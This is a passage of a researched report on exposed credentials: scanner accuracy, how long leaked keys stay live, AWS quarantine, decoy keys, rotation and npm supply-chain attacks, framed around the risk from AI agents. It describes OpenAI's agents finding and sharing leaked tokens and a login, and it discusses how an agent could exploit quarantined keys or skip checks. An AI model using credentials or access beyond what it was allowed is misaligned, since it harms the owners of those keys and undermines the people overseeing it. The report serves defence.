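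GitGuardian and Truffle Security both sell scanning, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. Their counts of live credentials deserve more trust than their counts of detections, because the issuer's server has confirmed each live one. But a live key can still be harmless. Demir and colleagues criticise an earlier Truffle Security scan of archived web pages, the subject of TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*, for failing to separate dangerous keys from those meant to be public. The same problem affects the Google API keys that make up about 6% of the new GitHub total, since some give access to paid AI models while others only display maps and are meant to appear in web pages.

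Academic work supports the general picture but is not fully independent of the vendors, since Demir and colleagues also used TruffleHog. Older studies show that the problem predates AI agents. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) cites research that found thousands of detectable credentials leaking on GitHub every day. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) found credentials in 8.5% of the images it analysed, which came from Docker Hub (337,171 images) and 8,076 private registries. Those figures are detections from smaller searches, so they are weak evidence of whether the problem has eased since.

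### Behind the login page

Some companies run their own code servers and Docker image stores and forget to password-protect them. In 2025 GitGuardian found thousands of these open to the internet. They contained 80,000 credentials, of which about 10,000 worked. On the GitLab servers 12% of the credentials worked, and in the Docker image stores 15% did.

Repositories that really are private are even more likely to contain credentials. GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A security firm normally sees private code only when the owner connects it to the firm's product, so these companies may not be typical. Strangers cannot read these credentials, so they are not exposed in the sense used so far, but an agent can use them once it has got in, as happened at Hugging Face.

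In late 2025, a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 copied credentials from machines that had installed infected software packages. GitGuardian examined the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, which often hold the keys for publishing software.

### How long they keep working

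In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as live in earlier years. It found that 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

GitGuardian sometimes shortens the first result to a claim that 64% of all credentials leaked in 2022 still work, which its data cannot support. The figure covers only credentials that were live when the firm first tested them, so it excludes those that were already dead and types the firm could not test. The share of all leaked credentials that still work after four years must be lower, perhaps much lower.

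The results are more useful for showing when credentials stop working. Almost a quarter of the 2025 group had stopped working by January 2026, when none of them had been public for much more than a year. The share of the 2022 group that still worked fell only from just under 70% in January 2025 to just over 64% in January 2026. Owners who revoke a credential mostly do so early. A credential that still works after a year will probably work for another, which makes old archives worth searching for an agent.

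In Truffle Security's GitHub scan, the median live credential sat in a file that nobody had changed for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. These ages cover only credentials that still worked, so they do not mean that a typical leaked key lasts two years.

Demir and colleagues found working keys that had been on public web pages for an average of 12 months. They tried to warn the owners by email and reached about 71% of the affected sites. Of 1,175 keys that worked at the start, 865 still worked after two weeks and 660, or 56%, after nearly six months. Warning owners helps, but it leaves most of the keys usable for long enough to matter to an agent that works in hours.

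### What share is powerful

The best evidence on permissions concerns tokens for GitHub, and it varies with the sample.

| Sample of exposed tokens | Can write | Can administer an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens in GitGuardian's 2025 report | 96% | Not given |
| 349 live GitHub tokens in Hugging Face datasets (Ayrey) | 64% with full write access | 32% |
| 119 live GitHub tokens on websites (Demir and colleagues) | Not given as a share | 11% |
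| 787 live Hugging Face tokens in Hugging Face datasets (Ayrey) | 30% | 9% |

Even the lowest of these shares leaves a useful number of working credentials. The 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access were of the same kind as the 14 that the agents shared in July, and Ayrey's scan had begun before that incident became public. Tokens also differ widely in how much access they give, which an average doesn't show. The 119 GitHub tokens from websites opened 9,720 repositories in total, but one token accounted for 3,496 and some opened none.

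In August 2026, Truffle Security reported that 9,308 leaked AWS keys still worked. That was 88% of the 10,616 keys retested, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed*. The firm linked 817 of the working keys to businesses, and 768 of those, or 94%, gave full control of the company's account. But it identified many of the owners by reading the account's contact details, which requires a key with broad permissions. This method would tend to miss a company's weaker keys, so 94% is too high an estimate for business keys in general. The 768 keys are still a serious finding, because each would give an intruder a company's computing power, storage and data.

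Many other live credentials give access to almost nothing of value. Ayrey found 8,594 working database logins, but the names suggest that most belonged to tutorials and side projects, and the median database of the most common type held only 2.8 megabytes. But one credential from the same scan gave access to personal data on, by Ayrey's estimate, 3.7% of the world's population. An agent that can test thousands of credentials without being noticed can discard the worthless ones and keep the few that matter.

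### Keys to AI services

Leaked keys to AI models could let an agent run at someone else's expense. GitGuardian detected 1.28 million credentials for AI services in public GitHub commits in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. As with the overall total, most of these may no longer work.

Ayrey's scan found 11,496 live keys to AI providers, including 742 for OpenAI and 26 for Anthropic. Pagani and Ivanov confirmed 199 live credentials on Docker Hub, 81 of them for OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face.

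Ayrey values the OpenAI and Anthropic keys at no less than $920,000 a year, assuming that a thief could spend $100 a month on each, the default limit for a new paying customer. The real figure could be lower, because an account may not be able to spend up to its limit, and a key can pass the test without any money behind it. Some keys belong to organisations with far higher limits, so the figure could also be higher. Either way, an agent would need only a few well-funded keys, and it could switch to another when an owner noticed the bill.

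### Do AI coding tools leak more?

AI tools now write much of the code that people publish, and GitGuardian's data suggest that this code leaks more credentials. In 2025, commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. They made up 0.4% of public commits but 0.9% of the leaks.

GitGuardian describes both rates as the share of commits containing an exposed credential. However, dividing all 28.65 million credentials by all 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%, which suggests that a commit with ten credentials was counted ten times. The annual rate for Claude Code is also higher than the peak of the firm's monthly series, which was 31 credentials per 1,000 commits in August. A yearly average cannot exceed the highest month, so the two must be based on different counts. The Claude Code rate was clearly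 above the baseline in mid-2025, but "twice the baseline" is only a rough measure of the gap.

The comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April, its commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones, and a longer commit has more room for a credential. Size alone could explain most of a twofold difference. Commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year, and by December Claude Code's leak rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for humans. GitGuardian links the fall to Anthropic's release of a better model in late September. The new model may have helped, but the rate had already peaked in August.

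*Agent or Human?* (2026) compared commits from the same repositories and the same period, and also found that Claude Code changed more lines per file than people did, so the difference in size does not come only from the kinds of project it is used for. The study did not measure leaks, though, and the kind of project could still affect how often they happen. A new app that calls several AI services needs more keys than a library of mathematical functions, and its author may be a beginner. A convincing test would compare leaks in commits of similar size, made with and without Claude Code by the same developers on the same projects.

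An earlier GitGuardian comparison has a similar weakness. In its 2025 report, 6.4% of about 20,000 repositories using GitHub's Copilot assistant had leaked a credential, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. The rate was also higher, at 5.1%, for repositories that use a secrets manager, a tool for keeping credentials out of code. GitGuardian doesn't blame secrets managers for this, because projects that need them handle more credentials. Projects that use Copilot may also handle more credentials, so the comparison doesn't show that Copilot causes leaks.

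AI tools can add to the supply of exposed credentials even if they leak no more per commit than people do, because they produce so much code. Claude Code made 22 public commits in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. At December's leak rate, that month's commits would have newly exposed about 28,000 credentials.

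## How does secret scanning work, and what does it miss?

Secret scanning works best when a key has a distinctive format, has just been published on GitHub, and comes from a company that acts on warnings. It often misses ordinary passwords, and it is much less effective against credentials in datasets and old posts, where OpenAI's agents found theirs in July.

### Recognising a key

Suppose the storage company from the earlier example issues keys that look like this invented one:

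`phst_7Qm2xVt9LbRz4KcW0aF3kP`

The prefix "phst_" identifies the company. The next 16 characters are random, and the last six are a checksum, which the company calculates from the random part. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, a guide for companies that issue keys, recommends all three features.

A scanner first searches for the pattern, here the prefix followed by 22 letters or digits. It then recalculates the checksum and compares the result with the last six characters. A 32-bit checksum, the size GitHub recommends, has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a string typed as an example will almost never end with the right one. Finally, the scanner can run the live test to check whether the storage company still accepts the key. The checksum can't replace this step, because a revoked key still has a correct checksum.

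Many credentials have no prefix or checksum. Scanners look for some of these by calculating entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a string's characters are. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. The 16 random characters in the invented key are all different, so each has a share of 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits per character. The password "Summer2026" scores about 2.9. A scanner that flags anything above 3.5 would catch the key but miss the password.

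A lower threshold would catch more passwords but would also flag more harmless text, because code is full of strings that look random, such as GitHub commit identifiers. To tell these from real credentials, some scanners also examine the surrounding code. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian said in SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* that the firm combines more than 600 detectors with a check on whether the program uses the string to gain access. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on decoy credentials, GitGuardian uses machine learning for this kind of classification, while TruffleHog relies on patterns and entropy. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's language model can find real credentials in labelled code files without flagging placeholders and harmless random strings.

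### How many do scanners find?

A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that point to real credentials, and its recall is the share of the real credentials that it finds. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) measured both for nine scanners, using 818 public repositories that contained 15,084 real credentials labelled by hand by researchers.

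Gitleaks, a free scanner, had the highest recall at 88%, but its precision was only 46%. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, and found 6% of the real credentials. TruffleHog found 52%. For every 100 real credentials, Gitleaks would find 88 and raise about 103 false alarms, while GitHub's scanner would find six and raise two. Basak and colleagues attributed the false alarms to overly general patterns and poor use of entropy, and the missed credentials to faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped file types.

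GitHub's recall is low partly because its partner scanning searches for formats that issuers have registered, and 38% of the real credentials in the test were private keys, which have no issuer to register them. The figures are three years old, and vendors have updated their scanners since. But the test probably overstates the recall of all nine scanners, because its candidates came from searches with 761 patterns, so it contains few credentials of the kinds that no pattern describes.

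Scanners designed for source code miss many of the credentials exposed on live websites. Some keys never appear in the repository because a company's software inserts them while packaging the site for publication. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation and identified 194 credentials that the applications sent to visitors' browsers. The best source-code scanner found 36.6% of them, and the best scanner designed for running sites found 77.8%. All nine scanners tested missed the same 27 credentials (13.9%).

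The organisation relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Gorijala also declares a conflict of interest as a developer, which calls for caution about the ranking of the scanners. Bias seems less likely to explain the 27 credentials that every scanner missed.

### Blocking the upload

GitHub's push protection can stop a credential before strangers see it. It scans code as a programmer uploads it and refuses the upload if it recognises a credential. GitHub's *About push protection* says the feature is on by default for anyone uploading to a public repository.

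The programmer can override the block. GitHub's *What is push protection?* lists three permitted reasons: the credential is for tests, the alarm is false, or the programmer will fix it later. Only the last leaves an open alert, and only if the repository's administrators have enabled push protection. If they haven't, overriding GitHub's default block creates no alert. Very large uploads can also get through. According to GitHub's *Command line push protection*, if the scan takes too long, GitHub scans the code after the upload, when a public repository has already exposed it.

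Some programmers also run a scanner on their own machines. McDaniel warned that a coding agent with permission to make commits may skip this check. The agent can't skip GitHub's block in the same way, because GitHub runs that check when the code arrives.

### Warning the owner

When GitGuardian finds a credential in a new public commit on GitHub, it emails the person who made the commit. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* describes a similar service, which runs TruffleHog on every upload. Hugging Face sends an email only if a live test shows that the credential works, and users can turn the emails off.

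Warnings about tokens in datasets often go to the wrong person. Ayrey traced the origin of most of the live Hugging Face tokens in public datasets and found that about 700 had been copied in from elsewhere, while owners had leaked only 63 themselves. The dataset's author gets the email but can't revoke someone else's token, and the token's owner may never learn that the dataset exists.

### Telling the issuer

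When GitHub's scanner finds a publicly exposed key issued by a partner company, it sends that company the key, its type and the URL where it appeared, so the warning doesn't depend on the key's owner reading email. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the scan also covers comments, wikis and unlisted snippets of code, and the company decides what to do next.

Companies respond differently to leaked tokens. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, revokes the token at once. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies the customer and lets them decide. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan, according to Ayrey. That limit may be why the 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset still worked.

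AWS restricts an exposed key without revoking it. It attaches a quarantine policy, a list of forbidden actions, to the user behind the key, then emails the owner and opens a support case. AWS says this avoids disrupting systems that depend on the key. The version of the list AWS last edited in March 2026 forbids starting servers, creating users, downloading stored files and running AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* reproduces the 2023 version, which did not cover downloads or AI models. Clark (2024) reports in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* that AWS has widened the policy in response to real attacks.

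A quarantined key can still do anything its permissions allow unless the quarantine list blocks it. The current list does not block reading database tables or fetching passwords from AWS's secrets manager, so an agent might use a quarantined key to collect credentials with more access. Quarantine also fails for root keys, which give full control of an account and which nobody can restrict. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* counted 10,625 root keys among 64,024 leaked AWS keys, about one in six.

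Many owners ignore the quarantine. Truffle Security found the quarantine policy on 929 of 7,590 leaked user keys that still worked in August 2026. The true number may be much higher, because it could list the policies of only 1,157 of those users. On 112 keys, it found a version of the policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left them working for about three years after AWS's warning.

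An experienced owner can turn off the block and ignore the warning. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had turned off GitHub's default block. The contractor's public repository, created six months earlier, held administrator keys to three of the agency's AWS accounts. After GitGuardian got no response from the owner, one of its researchers contacted a journalist. The repository went offline soon after the agency heard about it, but the AWS keys kept working for another 48 hours. Nobody had revoked them, though AWS may have detected and quarantined them, since a quarantined key also keeps working.

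### Who gets to a new key first?

Researchers publish decoy AWS keys and record who uses them to test whether issuers restrict leaked keys before thieves try them. In March 2023, Hercz uploaded one to GitHub. AWS attached its quarantine policy 67 seconds later, and a stranger first tried the key 13 seconds after that, though AWS's restrictions take a moment to reach all its systems. The stranger's requests failed because Hercz had given the key almost no permissions.

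Two broader tests compared places where keys can leak. Cybenari, a security consultancy, ran one and generally left a single key in each place. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the fastest uses of those keys, and prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translation of the original write-up, explains the test's design. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) covers a similar test by Clutch Security. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) timed AWS's response to keys leaked on GitLab, and Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) did the same for GitHub repositories that had been private.

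| Where the decoy was | First use, Cybenari | First use, Clutch Security | AWS's restriction, where a test timed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 127 seconds | Minutes | 67 seconds for a new commit (Hercz); 4.5 to 9 hours for a repository made public (Codatus) |
| GitLab | No use | 1 to 5 days | None in a week by default; 22 seconds with paid detection (ramimac.me) |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Under 60 seconds | No use | Not timed |
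| PyPI (Python packages) | 119 seconds | Hours | Not timed |
| Pastebin | 50 minutes | Hours | Not timed |
| Docker Hub | 6.9 days | Minutes | Not timed |

In both tests, strangers used keys on GitHub within minutes, but the results for npm and Docker Hub conflict. With so few keys in each place, chance could explain much of the difference. Cybenari also acknowledges that some of its results for packages may come from harmless services that download and run every new package.

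Codatus ran the largest of these tests on GitHub. It put a decoy key in each of 75 private repositories, then made them public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first stranger used a key after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight minutes, hours before AWS responded. GitHub may process a newly public repository more slowly than a new commit, but Codatus didn't investigate the cause of the delay. Codatus has an interest in the result because it is developing a tool, which it plans to sell, that warns companies when a repository becomes public.

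Of the 139 times strangers used the decoy keys, 126 came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked, and five came from a machine that went on to look for servers and databases. Some of the quickest users of decoys are security companies. When SANS Internet Storm Center published keys on GitHub, almost all the early attempts to use them came from a single company. But criminals watch GitHub too. Unit 42, a security research team, found a group that collected AWS keys there and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

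When a key leaks from a private server, the issuer may not know that it needs to revoke the key before someone uses it. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes decoy AWS keys left in files on an exposed AI server. In six cases, someone used a key, often from a different machine, between 30 and 105 seconds after a program had read it, and in a seventh case it took 37 minutes. Strangers were still trying one of the keys 17 hours after the researchers had shut the server down.

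These times are all for AWS, which is a particular target for thieves and has an automatic response, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a leaked key for a small company's service. They also matter less to an agent that searches old material, as OpenAI's agents did. The Pastebin login and the 14 tokens had remained usable since they became public, so the agents did not have to get to them before anyone else.

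### Gaps in coverage

GitGuardian, a competitor of GitHub, points out in *GitHub push protection* (2024) that push protection recognises only some types of token and does not check a repository's history. Other gaps come from where the credential is and who would have to act.

| Where the credential is | What scanning does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New public code on GitHub | Blocks known formats and tells partner companies | Ordinary passwords; key pairs split between two files |
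| Old commits on GitHub | Push protection does not check them | Old credentials in a private repository that becomes public |
| Private GitHub repositories | Nothing unless an administrator turns it on; alerts then go to administrators and the programmer | Credentials that an intruder can read after getting in |
| GitLab | Detection was off by default in 2024, and automatic response required the top plan | Most credentials in projects that keep the default settings |
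| Hugging Face datasets | Runs TruffleHog on each upload and emails the uploader | Credentials copied from elsewhere; any that fail the live test |
| Docker images and paste archives | Outside GitHub's partner scanning | Anything that no other scanner reports |
| Live websites | Source-code scanners do not normally read them | Keys inserted while a company packages the site |

When a credential has two parts, such as an AWS key's identifier and its secret, GitHub reports it only if both appear in the same file. This reduces false alarms, but an agent that can read the whole repository could easily match parts stored in different files.

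The paste archive is the hardest of these places to cover. GitHub and Hugging Face can scan what their users upload, but the owner of a site that hosts old posts may have no reason to look for credentials. Someone else has to search the archive and then find an issuer willing to act. A company's own database password has no outside issuer, so only the company can change it.

Even willing issuers may be unable to act on a large number of leaked credentials at once. Ayrey found too many live credentials to email every owner, and instead asked issuers to revoke them in bulk. Some issuers have no system for receiving a list of credentials to revoke. Building one would take little work, and would let one researcher's scan protect thousands of owners who never read their warnings.

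### False alarms, outages and help for thieves

A common complaint about scanners is that they raise too many false alarms. Basak and colleagues cite a warning that people stop using tools that do this. Hugging Face therefore emails users only about credentials that pass the live test. This spares them most false alarms, but it doesn't alert them to a real credential if the network fails during the test. Issuers can tolerate more false alarms than programmers can, because they can automatically check any string against their own records. That is a good reason to send them more reports, including doubtful ones.

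Automatic revocation can also break whatever still depends on the key, because it gives the owner no time to install a new one. GitHub advises owners to consider replacing a credential before revoking it. AWS's quarantine is a reasonable first response but a poor permanent one, given the keys that still worked after three years. AWS could set a date after which it revokes any quarantined key that the owner has not replaced. This would give owners time to avoid an outage and leave fewer old working keys for an agent to find.

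The most serious objection to secret scanning is that scanners help intruders as much as defenders. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes Shhgit, a free program that continuously searches public code for passwords and keys. GitHub also publishes a live feed of new activity that anyone can read, although according to ramimac.me, GitHub delays it slightly to give its own scanner a head start. A capable agent could write its own scanner, so withholding the existing ones would hurt defenders more than agents. Defenders have the advantage that only a key's owner or issuer can revoke it, but this helps only if one of them does so.

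Testing stolen keys is also risky for an intruder, because some may be decoys. *Canary tokens*, by the software company Grafana Labs, describes an intruder who tested a decoy AWS key. The test alerted the company's staff in real time, and they contained the intrusion within minutes. Decoys work less well in public, where so many programs try every key that an alert gives little information about who triggered it. The SANS researcher who put decoys on GitHub got so many alerts that he turned them off.

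## What do rotation, expiry and narrow permissions take away from an intruder?

Routine rotation, expiry dates and narrow permissions apply to every credential, so unlike secret scanning, they also limit the damage from leaks that nobody notices. Together they could disable most of the old credentials that an agent can now find in archives, and reduce what it can do with the rest. They do much less against an intruder who uses a fresh credential within minutes, or who is still inside the system when the owner issues replacements.

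### Replacing a key without breaking anything

To rotate the key in her photograph app, the programmer creates a second key with the same permissions while the old one keeps working. She installs the new key everywhere the app uses the old one and checks that the photographs still load. Then she revokes the old key and watches for failed requests, which may come from a copy she forgot or from a thief. If she knows that a thief is using the old key, she should revoke it first and accept the outage.

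Replacing a key that only one app uses takes a few minutes. But a company may have the same key in its build systems, its server images and a supplier's software. On the machines that Shai-Hulud 2 infected, each live credential appeared in eight places on average. GitGuardian says in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that many teams find doing nothing the safest short-term choice, because replacing such a key could break a live service. Often nobody knows who is responsible for a key, because the employee who created it has left, though the script that uses it still runs. People also have a reason to delay, because a failed rotation causes an immediate outage and everyone knows who caused it, while an old key may do no harm for years.

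A secrets manager makes rotation easier by keeping each key in one place, where programs fetch it when they need it. But McDaniel told SE Radio that companies end up with several secrets managers and cannot be sure they have rotated a key in all of them. A program also needs a credential to open the secrets manager, and that credential has to be stored somewhere too.

### The credential that somebody missed

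Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how malicious code took credentials from the software company's build machines on the evening of May 11, 2026. The company rotated every credential it believed the thieves had, but it missed one. On May 14 an intruder used that credential to start copying the company's private repositories, and a ransom demand followed. It took the company until late on May 17 to replace or suspend everything the thieves might have reached. The intruder never got into customers' systems.

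Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that someone stole a powerful token from the Trivy project, which makes a free security scanner, in late February. The team rotated its credentials on March 1 but left some of the old ones working. On March 19 the intruder published malicious versions of the scanner. The team removed them within about three hours, but the intruder published more on March 22.

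OSV's *CVE-2026-33634*, the public advisory on the attack, suggests that the intruder may have kept access after the first rotation because the team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once. Someone with one working token could have used it to collect the new ones. After Grafana Labs confirmed its own intrusion, it suspended all its GitHub applications within four hours and then replaced the remaining credentials. That order is safer but more disruptive, since everything that depends on those credentials stops at once.

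Replacing tokens one at a time also fails against an intruder who holds a signing key, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Revoking a stolen token can also trigger further damage. Unit 42 found that the malware behind the May 11 thefts checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files once it stopped working. Victims therefore had to clean the machine before revoking the token, which gave the thieves more time to use it.

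### Credentials that expire or stay put

A key with an expiry date stops working even if everyone forgets about it. McDaniel's favourite example is an AWS service that checks a program's identity and gives it a token that lasts five minutes. An agent searching last year's archives might find many of these tokens, but they would all have expired.

The program still has to get a new token every few minutes, and if it did so with a permanent key, an intruder could steal that key. Workload identity avoids this. The platform that runs the program can already identify the machine it is on and the code it is running, and signs a statement identifying both. The issuer checks the signature and returns a short-lived token, so the program never stores a permanent key. SPIFFE, an open standard, and SPIRE, software that implements it, do this inside a company. McDaniel said that doing it between companies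 is much newer, which is one reason API keys remain so common.

Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries, where programmers download reusable code. A package's maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow (an automated series of build steps) may publish it. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement of its identity, and the registry accepts the new version if the statement matches what the maintainer specified. GitHub also notes that if a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, people can investigate whether a thief uploaded the latest version.

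A bound credential works only with a private key that never leaves a particular machine, so a copy is useless anywhere else. npm, the JavaScript registry, has offered a weaker form since 2022, letting owners restrict a token to a range of network addresses (GitHub, 2022). Binding would have hindered OpenAI's agents in July, because they shared stolen tokens on a message board. It would not have stopped an agent that controlled a Hugging Face worker from using the worker's credentials from that worker.

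### A second factor and fewer permissions

A second factor is an extra proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a passkey, which is a private key held on the user's device. Passkeys resist phishing because they work only on the genuine website. PyPI (2025), the Python registry, reports that more than 52% of its active users have a phishing-resistant second factor. A second factor might have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the login they found in the Pastebin archive, because the leaked password alone would not have been enough.

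But an automated build can't tap a passkey either, so companies give their build machines tokens that skip the second factor. These tokens are the sort of credentials that end up in code.

Narrow permissions help even when the intruder is fast. McDaniel gives the example of a token that can only read a few database tables. A thief who uses it within a second still can't overwrite them. In July, read-only user tokens would have forced OpenAI's agents to find another account, and narrower permissions on Hugging Face's shared connector would have helped more.

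Least privilege takes work because somebody has to find out which permissions each program needs. A program with too few permissions breaks, just as it does after a botched rotation. A broad key avoids both problems, but it gives more access to anyone who steals it.

### Why the slowest revocations matter most

If credentials leak at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the number that are live at any moment:

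live credentials = new leaks per day × mean days that each stays live

Suppose 1,000 working credentials leak every day, owners or issuers revoke half within an hour, and the other half last two years, or 730 days. The mean lifetime is then about 365 days, so about 365,000 leaked credentials are live at any time. The table compares that case with three improvements and assumes each quick revocation takes a full hour.

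| Policy | From quick revocations | From the rest | Total live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half revoked within an hour, half last 730 days | 500 × 1/24 ≈ 21 | 500 × 730 = 365,000 | About 365,000 |
| 90% revoked within an hour, 10% last 730 days | 900 × 1/24 ≈ 38 | 100 × 730 = 73,000 | About 73,000 |
| Half revoked within an hour, half expire after 90 days | 500 × 1/24 ≈ 21 | 500 × 90 = 45,000 | About 45,000 |
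| 90% revoked within an hour, 10% expire after 90 days | 900 × 1/24 ≈ 38 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 | About 9,000 |

Almost all the leaked credentials that still work at any given time are ones that nobody revoked quickly. If half of leaked credentials are revoked quickly, a 90-day limit on the other half would reduce the number still working by more than raising the share of quick revocations to 90%, which would require much better scanning and responses from issuers. The limit's advantage may be larger in practice, since most of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as live in 2022 still worked four years later.

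These numbers are illustrative. The expiry period normally starts when a credential is created, so one that leaks halfway through a 90-day life has only 45 days left. If leaks were spread evenly over that life, the 45,000 would fall to about 22,500. But an owner who pastes each new key into the same public file gains nothing from expiry. The totals also describe the long run, because a limit that applied only to new credentials would take two years to clear the old ones. The issuer could speed this up by shortening the lives of existing credentials too.

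Having fewer live credentials to find also hinders some agents more than others. Marshall's scan of GitLab cost about four cents per live credential found. If only an eighth as many were live, each would still cost less than 40 cents, which would hardly deter an agent that wants any working key. An agent trying to get into one particular company would be affected more, because that company's key would be much less likely to still work.

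### What npm changed after Shai-Hulud

npm is the best test of these measures so far, because its owner, GitHub, imposed several of them on everyone who publishes there. The reason was Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that reached npm in September 2025. It hid in popular packages, stole credentials from the machines that installed them, and used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of further packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 affected packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

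GitHub said in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it would soon allow only three ways to publish packages: manually with two-factor authentication, with a token that expires after seven days, or through trusted publishing. PyPI had introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, but npm did not add it until July 2025.

The token limits that followed were looser than planned. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), from mid-October new tokens that could publish would last seven days by default, down from 30, but owners could choose up to 90 days, where previously there had been no maximum. GitHub also shortened the lifetimes of existing tokens so that they would expire by February 3, 2026, according to its *npm security update* (2025). On December 9, 2025, it revoked every "classic" token, the older long-lived kind, and began giving people two-hour tokens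 when they logged in, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

Owners could still create tokens that skipped the second factor. Until the end of July 2026, a thief with such a token could use it to create new tokens or add a maintainer to the package, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). The thief could then keep access after the stolen token expired, much like an intruder with a signing key. Both actions now require a second factor. Such tokens can still publish directly until January 2027, when GitHub plans to block this, more than a year after it announced the original plan.

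GitHub had reasons to go slowly. Gooding (2025) found that maintainers supported the plan but worried about their automated workflows and the work of managing tokens (*Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan*). The security firm Socket later described the removal of classic tokens as one of the most disruptive npm changes in recent memory.

Where trusted publishing is optional, most uploads still don't use it. PyPI says more than 50,000 projects use it, but they accounted for just over 20% of the files uploaded in 2025. For npm, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built a package, for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples include only packages with regular releases, so the share across all of npm is probably lower.

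### The attacks of 2026

Large attacks on npm continued after the changes. On March 31, 2026, someone took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. SecurityWeek reports that the intruder used a long-lived token, although under GitHub's rules it was probably less than 90 days old. Axios had set up trusted publishing for its main line of releases, but its workflow still supplied a token. The United Nations University notes that npm uses the token when both are present, so trusted publishing had not replaced it.

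In 2024, intruders published two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, through the project's own workflow, then two more with an API token that nobody had revoked. Trusted publishing protects a package from stolen tokens only if the registry stops accepting API tokens for that package. crates.io, the registry for Rust, has a setting that does this.

In May 2026 a new version of the worm did not need stored credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that on May 11 an intruder published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools, in six minutes. TanStack said that nobody had stolen an npm token. The intruder had planted code that ran inside the project's build process and took an identity token from the machine's memory. The token was valid for only minutes, but that was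 enough time to publish the packages.

A narrower trust rule might not have helped much against the TanStack attack. Unit 42 attributes the attack partly to a lack of least privilege, because npm trusted the whole repository rather than one workflow on a protected branch. But by Unit 42's own account, the stolen identity belonged to the project's normal release workflow, running on its main branch, and a narrower rule would also have allowed that workflow.

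Shorter token lives may not have forced intruders to find a harder route, because eight days later they returned to the old one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem* describes a wave of 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, which Unit 42 traces to a single compromised maintainer account. That was more packages than the original worm had reached. The comparison shows that a 90-day limit on token life is too long to contain a worm that needs an hour. It does not show that the new rules failed, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevented.

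Santos-Grueiro's study helps to explain why. In six of the 12 earlier attacks it reconstructs in detail, the intruder had only a publishing token, and in the other six the intruder had the maintainer's whole account. Shorter token lifetimes help against a stolen token, but someone who controls an account can create new tokens unless a second factor prevents it. The study also counts 4,229 malicious npm versions published between April 2023 and September 2026, of which 119 (less than 3%) came through a project's own trusted publisher. npm did not offer trusted publishing for most of that period, so the low figure is weak evidence that trusted publishing resists attack.

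GitHub has responded to fast attacks with staged publishing, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in May. Automated releases wait in a queue, and nobody can install them until a maintainer approves them with a second factor. This would be a serious obstacle to an agent working alone, since it would need the maintainer's device or cooperation. But staged publishing is optional, and a busy maintainer might approve a release without reading it. InfoQ (2026) quotes one commenter who expected it to slow the worm's spread but not solve the problem.

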